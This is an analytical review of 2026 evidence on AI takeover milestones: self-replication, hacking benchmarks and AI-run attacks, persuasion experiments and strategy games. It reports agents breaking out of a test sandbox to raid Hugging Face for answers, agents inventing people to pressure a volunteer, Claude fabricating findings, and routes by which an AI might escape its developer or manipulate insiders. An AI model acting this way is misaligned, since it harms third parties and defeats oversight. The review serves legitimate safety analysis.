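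An AI with even a little money would therefore not need two million television boxes for their computing power. Their advantage is that nobody could switch them all off at once, but defenders could still shrink the population by bringing the average number of successors per copy below one. Internet providers could look for television boxes that suddenly start sending several gigabytes of data, and Britain has banned weak default passwords on such devices.

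Paying for computing power would let copies use better hardware. The blog Root Cause suggests that an AI could earn some money from legitimate online work, though probably not enough to train new models, and considers it plausible that AI would turn to cybercrime. It puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. One such payment could rent a GPU for each of several hundred copies of a small model for a year. None of the replication experiments tested whether agents can earn money.

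Even a population of AI copies that could survive and grow would be far from able to take over. Karnofsky's argument involves hundreds of millions of AIs, each as capable as a human remote worker. Two million television boxes would run 133,000 copies of a much weaker model, each producing fewer words per minute than a slow typist. The copies would also lack other things his argument requires, such as human allies.

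Small models that can copy themselves could still be useful to a more capable AI. Copies scattered across the world could store its weights, steal passwords or earn money, and people who shut it down in one place could not be sure that it was gone. If the AI gained power by other means, the copies would make this harder to reverse. Replication seems more likely to contribute to a takeover in this way than through small models winning by numbers alone.

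### Checking the forecasting question

The 2023 forecasting question on replication requires an AI to replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. The results so far meet some of the question's conditions better than others.

*A conclusion by METR or a similar project.* Palisade is arguably similar, since it tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But it concluded only that models can replicate themselves, which is one of the three abilities. UK AISI, whose tests cover the most stages, concluded in 2025 that models were not yet a credible threat.

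Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were leading models when Palisade tested them, but neither copied its own weights. The models that did were not leading ones. It is unclear from the question whether a model must copy its own weights. If it must, neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 qualifies.

Of the conditions, the 2026 results come closest to meeting *effective strategies for replicating autonomously*. Models chose how to break in, transfer the files and repair failed installations, and Qwen3.6-27B produced three generations of copies without human help. A strict judge could still object that the researchers chose the targets.

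*Acquiring resources effectively.* The models acquired computers, and Guan and colleagues' worm acquired many. None of the models in the 2026 experiments had to obtain money or rent a server. On a generous reading, stolen computers might count as acquired resources, but "effectively" is hard to justify when the researchers had made sure there were computers to steal.

The 2026 experiments provide hardly any evidence that AI models can evade deactivation, because nobody tried to deactivate the copies. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could reinfect a cleaned machine, but they did not test it against people cleaning machines. They also deliberately gave it no way to hide.

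Palisade's chain ran on rented machines in four countries, but the researchers had set up those machines as targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that AI models broke into real systems because a misconfigured test gave them internet access after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. This is evidence that the models' hacking ability carries over to real targets, but not that they can copy themselves there.

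As of December 2026, the question therefore shouldn't resolve "yes". But the concerned group's forecast looks better than the sceptics' so far, because models have already shown much of one ability and part of another with four years left. The question also accepts close simulations, so researchers could get the missing evidence about deactivation without releasing anything on the internet. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network so that others can test defences on it. A security team could spend a week there trying to remove every copy of a worm built on a leading model, while the worm tried to keep at least one running.

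## Cyber tests and recorded AI-run attacks

The replication experiments used easy targets, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can hack. Other tests measure hacking directly. The simplest are puzzles that need a single skill, while harder ones require finding flaws in real software or attacking a simulated company network from start to finish. In 2026, the strongest models improved quickly on all of these tests. AI agents also broke into real companies, in a few cases without anyone telling them to.

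### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model has to recover hidden text, for example by breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does. According to UK AISI, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. OpenAI has since retired its own puzzles because they had become too easy for its models.

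UK AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of hacking task that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new rate of progress.

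### Flaws in real software

A *zero-day* is a flaw that a program's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. An *exploit* is a working method of breaking in through a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether a model can build exploits or find zero-days.

One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of published flaws raised its score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also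 have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. It found the flaws itself in both cases.

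Irregular, an outside security company, reported weaker results for Astra against strong defences than OpenAI did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. Astra may have had more time and more helpers in OpenAI's test, or the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

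### Simulated company networks

A real attack usually involves getting from one machine to many others, so UK AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. UK AISI reports that a later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both networks were undefended, and the agent started with a way in.

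UK AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately built-in route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed before a technical fault stopped its last one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that UK AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

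The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, its safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tests that both models took.

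| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how 262 programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | 1 | 10 |
| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 | 86 |
| Ten multi-stage attacks (average success) | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
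| Evasion puzzles (average success) | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy network | AISI | Never solved | 11 of 11 |

Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly any better at evasion, which matters most when someone is looking for the intruder. UK AISI's ranges can't test evasion by Astra against active defenders. UK AISI acknowledged in an earlier comparison of models that its ranges had none, and no penalty for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published in June, put agents under some defensive pressure. They fell for decoys set up to expose intruders, left signs that could alert defenders and often failed to build on an initial break-in. Those agents predate Astra, and repeating the test with Astra would be more informative than another perfect score on an undefended network.

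### OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability

OpenAI's safety policy has two levels of dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

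OpenAI began treating its models as High for cyber capability in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still at that level. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen safeguards, then released it on 3 September with limits on its hacking abilities.

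The classification required some judgement, since the wording refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. The catastrophes OpenAI plans for are a worm that spreads through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions. None of these would by itself leave an AI in charge, so OpenAI's threshold is not a threshold for takeover.

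### People using AI to attack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past Claude's training by pretending to be security professionals testing their clients' defences. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

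Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account. Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the speed and pattern of requests, but showed no calculation. That share is also a poor measure of Claude's control over the operation. Even if it did most of the work, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, and decided what to steal.

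Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives more of the missing detail and describes more damaging attacks. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body and emails from at least eight organisations. When security products detected its malicious software, the group's AI agents rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it.

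Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one 34-hour stretch, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations. The criminals also stole over a terabyte of data from another company and demanded a ransom. Even in these attacks, people set the goals and took the proceeds. The attacks are therefore good evidence that AI makes human attackers faster and more numerous, but only indirect evidence of what an AI could do in pursuit of its own goals.

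### Agents that attacked without instructions

Two incidents in July 2026 bear more directly on whether AI could take power from humans. In the first, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a hacking benchmark, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a zero-day vulnerability that let them get online, guessed that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke into it to get them.

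According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and copied four private collections of code. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, eleven days after the agents first got online.

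The agents also cooperated, turning an internal software service into a message board where they shared stolen passwords, tools and advice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* likewise describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. Coordination between AIs is one of the abilities in Karnofsky's argument that have no standard milestone, and here it appeared without anyone testing for it. But the agents had similar tasks and nothing to gain by competing, and cooperating to cheat on a test is much easier than maintaining an alliance against humanity.

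The second incident happened at UK AISI, which had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task legitimately. UK AISI isn't sure whether the agents knew that the people were real.

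Both incidents are evidence about propensity, which most tests don't measure, as well as capability. The agents broke rules to finish a narrow task, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. This tendency to break rules may be fixable. When OpenAI recreated the temptation to attack surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the better hacker. OpenAI cautions that passing such tests doesn't prove a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

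### From finding a flaw to controlling people

An AI that took power through hacking would have to find a flaw, use it to get in, stay in while defenders tried to remove it, and use its access to control people or physical systems.

There is now little doubt that AI can find security flaws. Astra has found previously unknown ones in browsers, databases, phones and an operating system, taking hours or days rather than months.

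The evidence for *gaining access* is nearly as good, because it includes attacks on real companies as well as simulations. Real attackers often don't need a new flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords that people had left exposed online. It is much less clear how AI would fare against the best-protected networks, such as those of intelligence agencies.

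The evidence is thinner for *keeping access*. The Russian-speaking group's self-repairing software suggests that AI can help an intruder stay hidden from automatic detection, but people were running that operation. The best evidence about agents acting alone comes from inside OpenAI. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service they were using as a message board. Staff noticed unusual activity the next day but decided not to stop the test. The agents stayed in control for about a week, until their own traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then shut them out and restarted its tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way through.

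The agents persisted in a sense, but mostly against people who hadn't realised what they were dealing with. Once defenders took the problem seriously, they stopped the agents. Hugging Face removed them within days, and UK AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the first alert. The agents weren't trying to survive, so these cases don't show how long an AI could avoid shutdown if it tried.

The evidence for *turning access into control* consists only of simulations and unproven claims. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could change the charging current of electric cars at customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't report that they did so. An AI could also use stolen secrets for blackmail, and the Russian-speaking group targeted the private messages of former Ukrainian officials. Still, victims of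 blackmail can go to the police, and the agent that pressured a volunteer in UK AISI's incident failed to get its code approved. Operators can often disconnect a hijacked machine or run it by hand.

Even a much worse attack might not change many people's minds about AI risk. In the 2023 forecasting study, the answer to the question about costly and deadly AI-enabled cyberattacks would not have changed the median concerned participant's view of AI risk either way.

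Hacking could matter more as a way for an AI to escape its developer than as a way to rule a country. An AI inside a leading laboratory might already be close to its own weights, large amounts of computing power and the systems that monitor it. The OpenAI agents started from a similar position and defeated some of the controls, though they used their freedom only to look for test answers. A deliberate escape attempt might be quieter and last longer. A range like Zero Energy would be a better test of that danger if it simulated an AI laboratory with a security team on duty.

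### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden onto defenders. Detecting a group's tools used to force it to spend time building new ones, but the Russian-speaking group's agents built replacements automatically. Attackers also need less skill. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they organised AI's work, rather than in their technical ability.

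Safeguards can weaken security if they hinder defenders. Willison (2026) sees the Hugging Face incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. The agents attacked with their usual restrictions reduced, while Hugging Face investigated with open models. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate defensive work, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

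This restricted access can also give defenders time to use the best models before attackers have anything similar. A company can also search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. UK AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

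But a patch protects people only once they install it. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to build its operating system exploit, so if attackers had a comparable model, a fix that took a month to reach most users would leave many of them exposed. Nobody has published figures showing that AI has made patches reach users faster. Defenders may also have less time before attackers can download a comparable model. In 2025 UK AISI found that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking. It has since measured a smaller gap, though it doesn't know whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly.

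Well-funded companies that update their software automatically may well end up safer than they were before AI, while hospitals, small firms and old industrial equipment become easier targets. That would harm many people, but a hostile AI trying to take power would also have to deal with the strongest defenders, who would probably have models about as good as it is. Hugging Face drove out a more advanced model than any it was using, but only after the agents had got what they could from 41 of its servers.

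## Persuasion experiments with human subjects

An AI seeking power over people would probably need some of them to cooperate, so changing people's minds is a common milestone. AI models have already reached it in survey experiments, where a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot shifts political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. But in the first long trial of ordinary chatbot use, hidden persuasion had almost no effect.

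### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most of these experiments have the same design. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, then randomly assign them to one of two groups. One group talks to an AI instructed to argue for a particular position. The control group talks to an AI about something neutral or sees no argument. Both groups then rate the statement again. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included nearly 77,000 British adults.

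Suppose both groups start with an average agreement of 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterwards the persuaded group averages 57 and the control group 47. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps from thinking about the question again, so the effect is 10 points. That average could mean that persuasion moved everyone by 10 points, or that it moved one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all.

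Some researchers instead count how many people end up supporting a policy, which can make the same conversation look more persuasive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured one openly persuasive chat both ways. The chat moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's range. Support for one version of the policy shifted by 21 percentage points, because many people were close to the line between supporting it and not.

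### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the 2025 study, the most persuasive unmodified model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March of that year, which moved people's views by 11.8 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models one of eight persuasion strategies. Offering lots of facts and evidence worked best, ahead of strategies such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

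Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. A forecaster therefore could not predict this milestone well from the next model's size.

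Small models can also become persuasive with help. The researchers had Llama 3.1-8B write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Zhou and Freeman's replication test spread the same Llama model across simulated household devices. But a copy running on a television box could not easily use this method, because the model choosing the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

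The evidence on tailoring arguments to individuals is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) paired people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute debate. GPT-4 was not clearly better than human opponents until it received six facts about the participant, such as their age and political affiliation. It then had 81% higher odds of winning more agreement, so it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the comparisons that weren't tied (1.81/2.81). The advantage was not statistically significant on topics where people held strong opinions.

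Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that personalisation added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues deserves more weight because it is larger, and the debate result from Salvi and colleagues has a wide uncertainty range (26% to 161%). Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so tailoring may help more when there is little room for facts.

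### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The factual claims that made models persuasive were often wrong. Across the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

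The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI trying to persuade people in a short conversation may have little to gain from lying, though lies could still help with a particular goal, such as getting past a security check.

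Information doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study. It reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 points to 13.

### Elections, petitions and manipulation

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised support for that candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views. The researchers instructed the chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-wing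 candidates made more false claims. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

People can state an opinion in a survey without committing to anything, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in another. It also made people give slightly more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

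The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, although it still worked. The chats changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while most of the signatures they produced came from existing supporters. Much of the earlier research measured only opinions, so it may be a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

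Persuasion can be reasonable, as when a good argument changes someone's mind, but a manipulator tries to get around a person's ability to reason. Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, while a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Participants could then act on their choice, for example by staking a bonus on an investment.

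In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as appealing to fear or creating false urgency. In others, they gave it a hidden goal without asking it to manipulate. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of replies when told to and in 9% when not. But the extra tactics often made no difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The model beat the cards most clearly on investments. It did worst on health, where, without the manipulative instructions, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

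Akbulut and colleagues also found that people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. Results from one country or subject area may therefore not hold in another.

| Experiment | People | Models | Compared with | Main effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | 19, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
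| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 | Human debaters | 81% higher odds with personal data | Straight afterwards |
| Lin and colleagues (US presidential study) | 2,306 | Chatbots for each candidate | People assigned to either chatbot | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 | Seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unrelated video; advertisement in one test | 20 percentage points on immigration (first study) | Straight afterwards |
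| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 in Britain | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Neutral chat | 13 and 20 percentage points more signatures | Straight afterwards |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 in three countries | Gemini 3 Pro | Cards with one-sided arguments | Strongest on investments, weakest on health | Straight afterwards |

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

All these experiments used paid participants, and in nearly all of them only one side made its case. In an election, people hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news, and can close a chatbot whenever they like. The one-month follow-ups show that some changes of opinion last, but there is no comparable evidence for actions. Signing a petition is also much easier than giving up a job or breaking the law.

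Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and voice features, and 3,160 American voters used it for at least four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

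Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, but that is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212. Some of the effect had probably worn off by the final survey, since it was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening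 to bring up basic income within a day of that survey.

People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it less, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that a chatbot also becomes less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

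A company determined to manipulate its users might do better than this, because the researchers deliberately kept their instructions restrained and didn't train the models to be persuasive. But they chose a policy on which few Americans have fixed opinions, so changing votes in a major election would probably be harder.

### Comparison with political campaigns

Vargiu and Nai estimate that real political advertising changes how people vote by less than one percentage point. This figure can't be fairly compared with the much larger effects found for AI, because AI was tested under better conditions. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and a campaign-style video in the same survey. The video moved opinion on immigration by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. On the minimum wage, an advertisement moved opinion by an estimated 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

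The chatbots were therefore about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisements. If AI persuasion weakened outside surveys as much as advertising seems to, it would shift votes by perhaps one or two percentage points. This is a rough estimate, since opinions on a policy are easier to change than votes, but it is close to what Velez and colleagues found.

The bigger obstacle is getting people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign, but finds that traditional campaigns can reach many more people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on whom to vote for.

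This could change. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information and that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen to listen, which makes the conversation more like the ones in the surveys. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns are also trying out AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

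### Three routes from persuasion to power

*Moving mass opinion* is the route with the most evidence, which suggests a modest effect. A shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election, and a company that controls a popular chatbot could change its instructions for millions of people at once. Heavy-handed changes would be easy to catch, though. In May 2025, people noticed immediately when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. An AI that swung an election would still have put a human politician in office, but the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study would have raised their estimate of catastrophic risk tenfold after such an event.

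An AI might instead manipulate a few people with access, such as an engineer who can copy a model's weights or an official who can approve a payment. None of these experiments tested that, and their average results are a poor guide to it because the AI would need only one unusually persuadable person. If 1% of employees would do what the AI asked and it could approach 200 of them, the chance that at least one would agree is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

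But each approach risks exposing the AI. If a tenth of the employees who refused reported it, the AI would have only about a 9% chance of finding a willing employee before someone reported it. How often people report suspicious requests may therefore matter as much as how persuasive the AI is. Researchers could measure both by having an AI ask consenting employees to break a security rule that is harmless to break.

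Some indirect evidence bears on this route. In the petition experiments, AI was best at getting people to act on views they already held, so an AI might do better by looking for sympathetic insiders than by trying to convert hostile ones. In the incident at UK AISI, an agent invented several people to pressure a software volunteer, who still refused, though one refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work.

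The third possibility is *influence through long relationships*. People may come to rely on an AI that remembers their lives and usually gives good advice, and stop checking what it tells them. The eight-week trial, the closest test of this idea, gives it little support. People's trust in the chatbot rose slightly during the first month, but its persuasive effect did not clearly grow over time. The effect was larger among people who already trusted it, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

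That trial tested a general assistant that slipped in remarks on economic policy. It doesn't show what would happen if someone had confided in an AI companion for years, or if a minister asked an AI for advice every day. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not study. An AI adviser could also influence decisions by choosing which options to present, perhaps without changing anyone's opinions. Such influence would resemble gradual disempowerment more than a seizure of power.

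### Persuasion in developers' safety policies

Two leading developers moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangers, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but the company dropped it from that list in April. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a research category, as it did with autonomous replication.

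OpenAI explained that it already bans people from using its products to manipulate political views, and has safeguards to support the ban. It also adopted five criteria for the dangers it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Mass persuasion would probably fail the last criterion, because opinions change slowly and can change back. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

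In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company argues that because AI is becoming part of everyday life, developers need to know that people can't misuse it in this way. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. The experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are part of the company's effort to measure the danger.

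OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for attempts to sway mass opinion than for the manipulation of insiders, where a single success could be quick and irreversible. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover such a case, but only if a person were directing the AI. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still classes manipulation as misuse, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework has a separate part on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but the capability levels there concern stealth, an AI's awareness of its own situation, and AI research. Neither company therefore has a threshold specifically for an AI that manipulates people for its own ends, the kind of persuasion a takeover would involve.

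## Games and simulations that test strategy and long-range planning

An AI that could talk an engineer into copying a file would still have to decide which engineer to approach, when, and what to do if the engineer told someone. Making such decisions well takes *strategic competence*, the ability to choose and revise plans over long periods, with incomplete information, against opponents who respond. The proposal to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents treats this as the ability that matters most, but researchers measure hacking and coding much better. AI now matches or beats experts at some parts of strategy, such as choosing experiments. There are only a few small tests of whole games against an opponent, and general-purpose models have done poorly in the longest ones.

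### Why strategy is hard to measure

Luck decides many games, so testers need a lot of them to tell which player is better. Suppose one player would beat another 55% of the time in the long run. The standard error of a win rate over n games is about 0.5/√n, so a 55% result is two standard errors from 50% only after about 400 independent games. Even then, the better player would win at least 55% of the games only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers need about 780 games. Outside games, there may be too few trials to separate skill from luck, because a head of government might fight only one war and an AI that tried to seize power might get only one attempt.

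Long games are also expensive and slow to run. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play 23 games of Civilization VI, a computer game about running an empire for hundreds of turns. Each game cost $31 to $229 and took two to eight hours. At those rates, 780 games would cost roughly $24,000 to $180,000 and take two to nine months on one computer.

Feedback in strategy is slow, and early signs can mislead. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games. In 8 to 68% of pairs, depending on the game, the position with the higher score at the time led to the worse result. The paper calls these pairs scoreboard traps. A player who invests heavily, for example, may trail for many turns before benefiting.

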